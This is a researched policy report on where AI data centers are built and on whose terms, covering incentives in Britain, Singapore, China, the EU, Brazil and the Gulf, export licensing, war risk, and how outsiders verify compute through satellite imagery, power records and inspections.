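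Lanarkshire has made the most visible progress. In August 2026, the National Wealth Fund, a state investment body, guaranteed £202 million of a £300 million package for the company DataVita, according to the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026). DataVita is using the money to expand one data center and build a second. The company said that customers had contracted for every megawatt, which suggests that demand would be strong even without the zone. But the fund's chief executive said that private finance can be hard to get for new infrastructure on this scale, so DataVita may have needed the guarantee to raise the money. The cloud company Nebius has made the first announced commitment to use capacity in the South Wales zone.

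### Singapore's competition for 200 MW

Singapore has little land for data centers or renewable power, and it stopped approving new data centers in 2019. Since then, it has awarded capacity mainly by competition. A pilot call for applications in 2022 led to awards totaling 80 MW for companies including Equinix, Microsoft and GDS, according to Withers' *Singapore's second data centre call for application*. DayOne, formerly GDS's international business, began building a 20 MW data center with its share, and the first phase was due to open in 2026, according to News Hub Asia's *Singapore's DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore*.

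The second call opened in December 2025 and offered at least 200 MW. In *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025), the Singapore Economic Development Board (EDB), a government agency, set out strategic, economic and energy criteria. A proposal should strengthen Singapore as a "trusted hub" for technology such as AI, and bring investment and activities such as research or training. At full load, the site must use no more than 1.25 units of electricity for each unit that reaches the computers. It must also get at least half of its power from approved green sources, which include biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen and ammonia, and solar panels built into or mounted on the building.

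More than 20 companies or groups applied. In August 2026, the government provisionally gave 50 MW each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres, according to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026). All four will build on Jurong Island, an industrial area where the government is developing a low-carbon data center park. If the 50 MW covers all of a data center's power use, each winner could run about 11,000 of NVIDIA's current accelerators at the required efficiency, or about 44,000 across all four.

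Some of the winners' promises require little extra of them. For example, they will use liquid cooling, but current AI racks need it anyway. The green energy rule is much more demanding. Few operators would voluntarily choose low-carbon ammonia over ordinary grid power, yet all four winners promised to exceed the 50 percent minimum. Singapore could ask for this because it had five times as many applicants as awards and no obligation to approve any of them. It won't be clear until the sites open whether the winners can get enough of these fuels at an affordable price.

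The 2019 pause made the later competition possible. The Frontier State's *The AI Infrastructure Triad* argues that the pause forced operators to compete on efficiency and produced a more sustainable industry. That is plausible for the sites Singapore approved, but it leaves out the data centers that companies built in other countries while they waited, which may be less efficient. Singapore's approach is also slow. Officials took almost nine months from the call to provisional awards, and they don't expect to review the need for another call for 18 to 24 months.

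China also requires data centers to get 80 percent of their power from renewable sources by the end of the decade. The requirement is national, so companies can't avoid it by moving to another province, and it makes windy and sunny regions like Inner Mongolia more attractive. It could therefore move more data centers west than electricity prices have.

### Discounts for Chinese chips

In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for some of the largest data centers if they used Chinese chips. TechRadar's *China offers Alibaba and other domestic giants half-price data center energy* names Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia as the leading provinces. The discounts would lower the price of electricity to about 0.4 yuan (5.6 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power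 discounts to AI companies using China-made chips*. The provinces reportedly also offer cash that could cover a data center's running costs for about a year.

This is an unusual use of an electricity price. A normal discount rewards a company for where or when it uses power, whereas this one depends on who made the equipment. It may also offset a real disadvantage, because most Chinese accelerators need more electricity than NVIDIA's for the same work. If a Chinese chip needed 50 percent more, halving the price would leave the operator with a bill 25 percent lower than NVIDIA chips would cost at the full price:

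1.5 × electricity used × 0.5 × price = 0.75 × the original bill

The discount alone probably did not persuade anyone to switch to domestic chips. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) reports that Beijing had banned certain NVIDIA chips two months earlier, in September. The discounts followed complaints from technology companies about the extra cost of domestic chips, according to Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025). If electricity is about 5 percent of a data center's cost over three years, halving its price saves 2.5 percent of that cost. A company with a free choice would hardly give up much better chips for that. The ban changed what companies bought, and the discount reduced the cost of complying with it.

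The discount still gives companies a reason to choose the western provinces over the coast, and The Strategist expects it to increase the use of underused sites. But all these accounts rely on the same *Financial Times* report, which cited unnamed sources, and none gives the number of data centers that received the discount.

### European owners, American chips

On June 3, 2026, the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would steer where AI capacity is built and who owns it. The act is not yet law, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text. *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a European Parliamentary Research Service briefing updated on November 18, lists it as legislation in progress.

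The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would require member states to facilitate "data center acceleration zones", areas designed to have enough power, according to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). Projects there would get permits more easily. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* adds that the EU would designate strategic projects and monitor supply and demand for computing capacity. The Commission wants to triple the EU's capacity. These measures resemble Britain's zones and carry the same risk of rewarding projects that companies have already planned.

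The ownership rules apply to cloud services that public bodies buy. The proposal sorts these services into four "Union assurance levels", with stricter rules on European control and data location at the higher levels. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said most public services would fall into levels 1 and 2, while levels 3 and 4 cover "extremely critical areas". Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* quotes her as saying the US CLOUD Act makes it difficult for American companies to reach level 3. National authorities would be responsible for the audits.

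The act would therefore have little effect on most public contracts. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, written for the think tank Open Future, Irion and Warso (2026) estimate that about 70 percent of public sector activities would stay at level 1. Level 2 would still admit the "sovereign cloud" services that American companies already sell. Level 3 would generally exclude companies under non-EU control, but the Commission could admit companies from countries it recognizes as "associated". Irion and Warso conclude that the act would probably preserve the status quo. Some non-EU companies, however, consider the proposal discriminatory.

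Both criticisms can be right, because they concern different contracts. An American company could lose its contract with a defense ministry and keep its contracts with nearly every town hall. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) describes the four levels as a price list. European ownership costs more and may mean weaker services for some years, so the EU would pay for it only where it worries most about foreign access.

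The levels leave out hardware, so a German cloud company could reach the top ones with American chips. The Chinese discounts, by contrast, reportedly depend on the chips and not on who owns the data center. A government that wanted full control of its compute would need to cover both chips and ownership, which neither policy does.

### Compute for domestic users

The EU's planned AI gigafactories are meant to give European companies and researchers a place to train large models. In June 2025, the Commission received 76 nonbinding expressions of interest. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received its first chips that same month and was running an estimated 100,000 by December, about as many as the EU plans for one gigafactory. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the Commission had not issued its formal call for proposals by December and that no construction had begun by June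 2026, so the gigafactories could not yet provide computing power to the users they were meant to serve.

Brazil tried to get private companies to reserve compute for users in the country. In September 2025, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva created a tax regime called Redata through a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect immediately. Redata suspended federal taxes on data center equipment. In return, operators had to provide at least 10 percent of their capacity to the domestic market, use clean or renewable electricity, and invest the equivalent of 2 percent of their equipment purchases in Brazilian research and development.

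At a 100 MW site with about 20,000 accelerators, the reservation would cover about 2,000 of them. Its effect would depend on the operator's customers. A data center that already sold half its capacity in Brazil would meet the condition without changing anything, but one that planned to serve only American AI developers would have to find Brazilian buyers, perhaps at a lower price. The measure reserved capacity for the domestic market rather than specifically for startups or universities, so a big bank could have bought all the reserved capacity.

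Redata was a provisional measure, which expires unless Brazil's Congress turns it into law within 120 days, not counting recesses. The lower house passed a replacement bill in February 2026, but the Senate did not vote on it before Redata lapsed later that month. Data centers take years to plan, and few companies would commit billions of dollars because of a tax break that lasted five months. The 10 percent condition therefore had almost no time to affect what companies built, and it can apply to new projects only if a later law restores it.

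### Is it better to offer money or speed?

Tax breaks are the most common way to attract data centers, and governments can easily outbid one another. India, for example, has offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) warns that excessive incentives could leave the public with much of the financial and technological risk while companies keep most of the gains. It also warns of a race to the bottom, in which countries with rising debts keep undercutting each other.

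Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments not to spend scarce public money on such a profitable industry. They suggest faster reviews for projects that meet conditions such as using clean energy, paying for grid upgrades or committing to pay taxes. In their ranking of ten countries' attractiveness for data centers, India would rise from fifth to second if it got projects running a year sooner.

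In Britain, getting power sooner could be worth far more to a data center than getting it cheaper. The government estimates that its price discount could save a 500 MW data center up to £80 million (roughly $105 million) a year, which is consistent with the Scottish rate if the site runs at about three-quarters of full load. By the American estimate, opening a data center of that size a year earlier would be worth about $2.75 billion, as much as 26 years of discounts. The British government says the zones could bring power up to five years sooner. If it can deliver power even one year sooner, it could ask companies for far more than it does now.

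When a government speeds up a growth zone by giving it capacity from the connection queue, a factory or housing project further back may have to wait longer. A government can also only speed up a project if it controls the causes of delay, so it can move the project up the queue but can't shorten a three-year wait for a turbine.

### Why do so few conditions concern AI safety?

These policies aim at regional growth, clean energy, national industry and independence from foreign suppliers, and none of them requires a developer to have its models tested or to report what it trains. A government trying to catch up has little reason to add such a condition, because it might lead the developer to build elsewhere.

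Some governments can also regulate developers without relying on siting conditions. The EU's AI Act already places safety duties on companies that offer the most capable models in Europe, wherever those models are trained. A siting condition would cover only models trained at European sites, and few leading models are trained there.

Singapore could add a safety condition most easily. Its officials already compare whole proposals, and they could give credit to operators whose tenants agree to independent testing. With 20 applicants for four awards, some would probably accept the condition. But all four winners are mainly landlords, so they would have to put it in their leases. At 50 MW, the sites are too small to train the largest current models, though they could run them for many users once trained.

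The EU proposal could conflict with calls from some AI safety advocates for large sites to have a way to shut down in an emergency. Virkkunen said the strictest levels should ensure that nobody can activate a "kill switch" on a critical service. The concern is reasonable, since European customers lost access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 because of an American order. A rule could meet both goals if it blocked foreign governments from shutting down a service but let a designated European authority do so.

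## What do energy-rich countries gain by hosting AI?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has plenty of electricity and officials who can order state-owned utilities to deliver it, which is what AI companies most want from a host. It also has money to invest. But it makes no advanced chips, and American companies need a US government license to ship their chips there. The two sides have therefore agreed to a trade in which American companies get powered sites and Emirati capital, and the UAE gets chips, cloud services and a share in an industry that it hopes will replace some of its oil income.

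### From a minority stake to a 5 GW campus

The main Emirati partner is G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. American officials worried that China could get access to US technology through G42. In late 2023, the company announced that it was cutting ties with Chinese technology firms and selling its investments in China, according to *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42* in Middle East AI News.

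In April 2024, Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, and Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, joined G42's board (Microsoft, 2024). G42 agreed to move its data platform to Microsoft's cloud. The companies also signed a binding agreement to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers. They developed the agreement in close consultation with the US and UAE governments.

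These commitments helped Microsoft get chips into the country. In a November 2025 post, Microsoft said licenses from the Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 NVIDIA A100 chips in the UAE. In September 2025, the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400. An A100 has about a third of the computing power of an H100, so the total is roughly 26,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.5 percent of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

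On May 15, 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the U.S. and UAE governments unveiled a far larger project, a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 would build it on ten square miles, American companies would help operate it, and nuclear, solar and gas plants would power it. The UAE promised strict measures to keep chips and computing access from unapproved users, and both governments would tighten checks on customers. The compute is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", so an Emirati bank or ministry would normally rent it through one of those companies.

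In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers for Stargate, the joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025) also lists Emirati investments in American energy systems, chip factories and critical minerals.

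G42 received its own chip approval in November 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300s if it meets security and reporting requirements. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that the department's export-control bureau is to monitor compliance. The US government has placed security conditions on chips in Abu Dhabi while dropping Biden's security terms for AI data centers on federal land. It could set conditions in Abu Dhabi because they are attached to the export license rather than to the site.

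That approval covers only a small part of the campus. OpenAI's data center in Abilene ran about 100,000 chips of the same generation on a little over 200 MW. At that rate, 35,000 chips would need about 70 MW, which is about a third of the campus's first 200 MW and 1.4 percent of the full 5 GW. Chips for the rest of the campus would depend on licenses for American cloud companies or further approvals for G42.

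By early December 2026, builders had finished the two buildings for the campus's first 200 MW, and G42's subsidiary Khazna was starting to test them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) reported that the campus was still being commissioned on December 9, so none of its capacity was in regular use yet. Khazna was also about to hand over a separate 100 MW data center in the emirate of Ajman (Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*). The campus buildings went up during a war and were finished about 19 months after groundbreaking. If testing ends by March 2027, the project will match the 22 months that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated for the UAE in peacetime.

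### What stays in the host country

Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE from 2023 to 2029, including about $10.1 billion in capital spending on data centers. If computing equipment makes up 80 percent of that capital spending, as is typical, roughly $8 billion will pay for hardware from abroad. The UAE gains more from Microsoft's spending on operations, construction and its stake in G42, but Microsoft employs only about 1,000 people there.

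Access to AI may matter more than the spending. Microsoft's data centers in the UAE offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the company estimates that 59.4 percent of the country's population uses generative AI, the highest share in the world. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the first gigawatt of the new campus could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models. But having chips in the country doesn't guarantee that access, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed.

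The UAE could also gain influence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that AI data centers will use more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030. A finished 5 GW campus would be a little under 5 percent of that, and they think even a single-digit share could give a host some of the influence of an oil producer. But Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the campus, at full size, could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country does now.

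### Other hosts make different bargains

Saudi Arabia is trying the same exchange but is further behind. Its sovereign wealth fund founded the AI company Humain in May 2025, and Humain received the same approval as G42, for up to 35,000 chips. The newsletter powershiftchronicles reports that Humain is targeting 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6.6 GW by 2034, but has a financing framework for only about 250 MW, worth up to $1.2 billion. If buildings and electrical equipment cost $12 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for less than half of the buildings and equipment for 250 MW, and none of the chips. In September 2026, the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported that Humain planned to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors and considered itself on schedule despite the war.

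Hosts with hydropower have asked for much less. In the Nordic countries, AI companies mostly sign ordinary power purchase agreements, with no stakes in national AI companies and no deals between heads of state. Quebec mainly wants a higher price for its power. Hydro-Québec has proposed charging data centers above 5 MW about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly double what other large industrial customers pay. A 100 MW site at full load would pay about 57 million Canadian dollars a year more than it would at the ordinary industrial rate. This would give Quebec a reliable income, but no claim on chips or models.

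The newsletter calls the Gulf states "compute petrostates" because they use oil money to buy a place in advanced AI. The name fits how they pay for it, but they still need licenses from another government to get the chips.

### How export rules tie chips to places

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips by sorting countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could import the chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes were almost entirely barred from importing them. All other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, faced caps on how many they could import.

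The biggest American cloud companies could have applied for a general authorization to build abroad, but they would have had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. A company would have needed more than 14 GW worldwide (1 ÷ 0.07) to put the equivalent of 1 GW in the UAE, so the 5 GW campus would have been practically impossible for years.

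The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The Abu Dhabi campus was unveiled on the day the rule would have taken effect. Controls from October 2023 stayed in place, and they require a license to send advanced chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Since the withdrawal, the Commerce Department has approved Gulf sales company by company. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, calls this approach "Compute Diplomacy".

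Individual licenses let officials ask each buyer for specific concessions, such as cutting ties with China or investing in American data centers. Fixed caps would have protected the American share of compute no matter how attractive a particular deal looked. But the caps also treated many friendly countries as security risks, which gave those countries a reason to look for other suppliers.

### Where does it pay to build?

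The Carnegie study by Phillips-Robins and colleagues values each site in its ten-country comparison as the cash it would earn over 12 years plus its resale value at the end, with future money discounted by 6 percent a year. A chip rents for $10 an hour at first and for less as it ages. It is in use 70 percent of the time, so it earns about $61,000 in its first full year.

The discount rate explains most of the cost of delay. At a 6 percent rate, if a $10 billion site opens a year late and everything else stays the same, it is worth $10 billion ÷ 1.06, or $9.43 billion, today. That loss of $566 million is close to the study's figure of about $550 million. A company that paid 12 percent for its capital would lose almost 11 percent of the site's value. Neither figure includes the loss of customers to a faster competitor, so a developer racing to release a better model could lose much more.

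Before accounting for the effects of the war, the UAE ranks first and the United States second, followed by Finland, Canada and India. Germany is last. The order at the top could easily change. The United States would fall to fifth if its projects took a year longer, and would overtake the UAE if they were nine months faster. The study assumes that compute earns the same everywhere, but it found that cloud prices differ by up to 10 percent between most of the countries, enough to outweigh the UAE's narrow lead. Its evidence that slow countries lose business is much stronger than its evidence that the UAE is a better place to build than Texas.

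### Should democracies keep AI data centers among themselves?

Companies have good reasons to build abroad. In 2024, the Institute for Progress estimated that AI data centers could need more than 130 GW of additional power worldwide by 2030, while American generation was forecast to grow by only 30 GW. American power growth has sped up since, but the grid is still a bottleneck. Nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE, so it is a good base for serving Asia and Africa. Building there also gives the UAE a reason to stay with American technology, since its AI industry would suffer if it went back to Chinese suppliers.

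The Institute for Progress nevertheless wanted the most powerful models trained in the United States. It argued that the US government would have less oversight of models trained abroad, and that foreign spies could steal them more easily. American agencies can respond to an attack on a site at home without another country's permission. A host government could also seize a foreign site, along with any model files the developer hadn't encrypted or erased in time. Chips might leak to China through resale, or Chinese companies might rent them under another name. The agreements with G42 use security standards and customer checks against leakage, but these can't stop a host government from seizing the site.

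Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that Gulf governments have close ties to China and want to use AI for surveillance. Customer checks would not prevent an approved government agency from doing so. They also doubt that the Gulf can build enough. Gulf countries generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues would still work with the Gulf, but as a smaller part of a "compute coalition" of democracies. Canada could contribute hydropower, northern Europe wind and a cool climate, Australia sunshine, and Japan and the Netherlands chipmaking equipment. Members would speed up approval of each other's investments and agree on rules for transparency and outside testing of major AI developers. The United States could also give members easier access to chips, much as the tiers did, but preferably by agreement. Phillips-Robins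 advised Biden's commerce secretary while her department was writing the tier rule.

Common rules would keep developers from playing members off against each other, and preferential access to chips would make leaving for the UAE less attractive. But the members compete for the same data centers. India already offers a long tax holiday, and a loose network has no way to stop a member from also offering weaker rules. Allies may also hesitate to depend on American chips and models after the June 2026 order.

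### Who can hurt whom at a half-built campus?

At a hypothetical 1 GW campus in the Gulf, a state company owns the buildings and supplies the power, and an American cloud company owns and runs the chips. Half of the campus, 500 MW, is running. The buildings for the other half are finished but empty.

| Threat | Damage to the other side | Cost to whoever carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| The host cuts the power | The cloud company loses up to $1 billion of revenue a month | Lost rent and power sales; local users lose service; future chips are at risk |
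| The US government withholds chips | About $6 billion of buildings and equipment stays idle | Small if the chips can run elsewhere |
| The cloud company stops software support | Local customers can lose service within hours | It loses the revenue from its own chips |

A power cut would quickly cost the cloud company nearly $200 million a month in revenue per 100 MW, by the study's figure, or nearly $1 billion for 500 MW, assuming new chips and full use. The same 500 MW of electricity is worth only about $22 million a month to the host at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. The main deterrent for the host is that, after a cut, it would probably never get the chips to fill the empty half of the campus.

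Withholding chips works more slowly, and the cloud company's loss depends on whether chips or power are scarcer. If chips are scarcer and other sites have power, the company can install them elsewhere and lose little. If power is scarcer, the chips may sit unused in a warehouse. This is a serious possibility, since Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has called power the company's biggest problem. The host, however, has few other suppliers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made only 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, measured by computing power, and the UAE has promised to cut its AI ties with China.

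If the cloud company withdrew its engineers and software, the host could take over the chips and try to run published models on them. G42 would be better at this than most hosts because it helped develop Jais, a large Arabic language model. It would still lose access to the leading American models.

The United States therefore has the stronger position while much of the campus is empty. Its advantage shrinks as the chips arrive and returns when they need replacing, a version of the obsolescing bargain. Licensing chips in small batches would prolong that advantage. The real campus is only 4 percent built, so the UAE still has a lot to lose. The UAE's investments in American data centers also restrain it, because the US government could freeze them if the UAE seized an American company's equipment.

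### Data centers as military targets

Neither side in that example could prevent an attack by a third country. In March 2026, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In September, Amazon's website still listed its cloud services in the region as disrupted, The Straits Times reported. Cloud companies usually protect customers against the failure of one building by keeping copies of their data in others nearby, but this helps much less when missiles and drones hit several buildings in the same region.

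In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the new campus, as a potential target and included a map of its supposed location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack. The base may bring better air defenses, but it also gives an enemy another reason to attack the area.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated what a war would do to the value of a data center in the UAE:

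| | No war | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | None | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | None | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance per year, as a share of capital spending | None | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with a US site | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

The study's insurance assumptions may be too low. It cites an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf jumped to 5 percent of the amount covered. At that rate, fully insuring a 100 MW site that costs $5 billion including chips would cost $250 million a year. Over 12 years, the total after discounting would be about $2.1 billion, or a fifth of the site's value. Few operators would insure everything or pay wartime prices for that long, but a company bears the risk of whatever it doesn't insure.

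Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE was revising the campus. Four of them expected a network of data centers around the country instead of a single site. Officials were considering air defenses, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. Construction of the first phase would continue with some added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect costs or timing. Spreading the campus out would limit what one strike could destroy, but each site would need its own power supply and defenses. A large training run would also depend on the fiber links between sites.

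## What can outsiders learn from a site and its power use?

Iran's armed forces could publish a map of Stargate UAE because nobody can hide a construction site of that size. Researchers and competitors also study data centers from outside, and their findings might one day help countries check whether others are keeping an agreement on AI. Outside evidence is good for establishing whether computing capacity exists at large sites, but it gives only a partial picture of who is using that capacity and hardly any information about what they are running.

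### Finding a large data center

Outsiders can recognize a large AI data center by its cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that billions of dollars' worth of chips would overheat without massive chillers, which usually stand on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI also looks for rows of backup generators and a substation. Warehouses can be just as large but rarely have all three.

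A search for a data center usually starts with a hint. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers scanned images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon data center in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

Public records provide details that the images don't show. An application for an air permit typically lists the number and size of the backup generators. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though less often at the very largest sites. Tax agreements and utilities' announcements can reveal who owns the site or how much power is planned for it.

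Epoch AI has covered 96 data centers in this way, with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power. It estimates that its database included 46 percent of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. The database leans toward the United States and leaves out many sites below 100 MW, so the compute it misses isn't necessarily hidden.

### Checking what companies announce

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images with companies' claims. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had also promised to open the site by September 2025, and later moved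 the end of the first phase to December 2026.

Outside evidence changed what xAI did in Memphis. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus data center, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra ones. It received approval for 15 permanent turbines in July, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The photographs mattered because people could compare them with the permitted number of turbines, but no permit sets a number of chips.

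### From cooling units to chips

Epoch AI starts by counting a data center's cooling units and measuring their fans. It has used the specifications of hundreds of products to work out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers converts to about 212 MW. This close match supports using fans to estimate cooling capacity, but it doesn't show how much of that capacity the computers need.

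Epoch AI then converts cooling capacity into IT power, the power used by computing hardware, by dividing it by an allowance for heat from lights and power supplies, and checks the result against other evidence. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, it had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Dividing that by 1.4, its standard ratio of total power to IT power, gives 105 MW of IT power per building.

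The last step is to divide by the power each chip needs. NVIDIA rates the Blackwell chips in Abilene at 1.2 kilowatts each, and Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and the network.

147 MW ÷ 1.4 ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.74) ≈ 50,000 accelerators per building

The lowest and highest of the six power estimates would give about 47,000 and 65,000 chips. If cooling were the only evidence, the range would be wider. Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time, which here means 36,000 to 70,000 chips. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a larger error. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, it got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

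A good power estimate can still go with a poor estimate of compute, because chips improve so fast. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives every building on one campus the same 79 MW of IT power:

| Building | Start of operation | Compute added (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 |
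| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 |

Images don't show which chips are inside the buildings, so Epoch AI infers them from the opening date and from what Google was acquiring at the time. If Google replaced the chips in the first building with the kind used in the third, the first building's compute would nearly triple, but the building might look the same from outside.

### Who is using it?

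Epoch AI lists Google as the owner of the Omaha chips and Google DeepMind as their user, but marks the user as "speculative". Permits and company statements often identify a building's owner, but contracts between cloud companies and AI developers are often secret. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so uncertainty about who uses the chips affects two of the developers that an agreement on AI would most need to cover.

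Even a published contract may not show which developer uses a particular building. For example, a contract might show that a developer rents computing capacity from Amazon, but Amazon can move the developer's work between buildings. A long lease on a whole campus, like the one OpenAI plans in Ohio, is much better evidence.

### What is it running?

Electricity records can show how busy a site is. A data center's average power draw is typically 60 to 80 percent of its capacity, so one drawing almost nothing is probably unfinished or idle. But a utility bill doesn't show whether the computers were training a model or answering users' questions.

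*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in simulations that a trusted power meter at the facility could usually distinguish a large training run from inference. The method requires access to the site and has not been tested on data from a real facility. Like any physical test, it also couldn't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that power measurements alone would work against a government determined to cheat, which could disguise its training by running it less efficiently. They see more promise in combining power measurements with brief access to the code. An inspector would record the power pattern while confirming that the chips were doing permitted work, and later readings would have to match that pattern.

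### Smaller and undeclared sites

Small data centers are much harder to identify by satellite. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the boundary at about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. This figure relies on a single study, in which software recognized every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below it. Smaller sites may share a building with other businesses or use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a government might be able to hide a larger site, though hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult.

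Sales records put a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster. In one count of 20.2 million AI chips, researchers could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

Utilities can look for sites that satellites miss. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers groups as small as 16 H100s, which would draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 American households. A group that size would draw that power day and night, whereas most businesses use far less when they close. In a sample of 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six had such a steady load.

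British Columbia provides a precedent. Cannabis growers there were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year in the early 2010s. BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters, and looked for thieves where the two didn't match. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, so the utility was finding loads about as small as that of 16 H100s.

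An AI developer that paid its bill, however, would not leave the gap in the accounts that growers left when they stole power. If its computers shared a meter with a much larger customer, the utility might see nothing odd. Parshall would then rely on physical inspections. Parshall estimates that many scenarios would require roughly 30,000 a year, about as many as the US workplace safety agency carries out. The method also requires a government to search the electricity records of millions of businesses. Parshall notes that American law protects businesses less than homes, but otherwise leaves the privacy question aside. A foreign government that wanted to cheat could also refuse to share the records.

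### What would an international agreement need?

Scher and Thiergart, who consider what the United States and China would need in order to trust each other, would track chips first and data centers second. They point out that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 MW, and that the world had around 500 data centers above 10 MW, most of them unconnected to AI. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory.

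Each country would have to declare its AI data centers and the chips already in use there. Inspectors would visit to count a random sample of the chips, and cameras would then show if anyone moved chips out. Scher and Thiergart consider this technically feasible now, though politically hard. A remote alternative, in which each chip sends evidence of its location, would need better protection against tampering.

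Site evidence would mainly help catch false declarations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using satellite and infrared images, and records from companies that supply data centers, to choose suspect sites for inspection. It also suggests that inspectors check a data center's design, as nuclear inspectors do at nuclear facilities, to look for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips.

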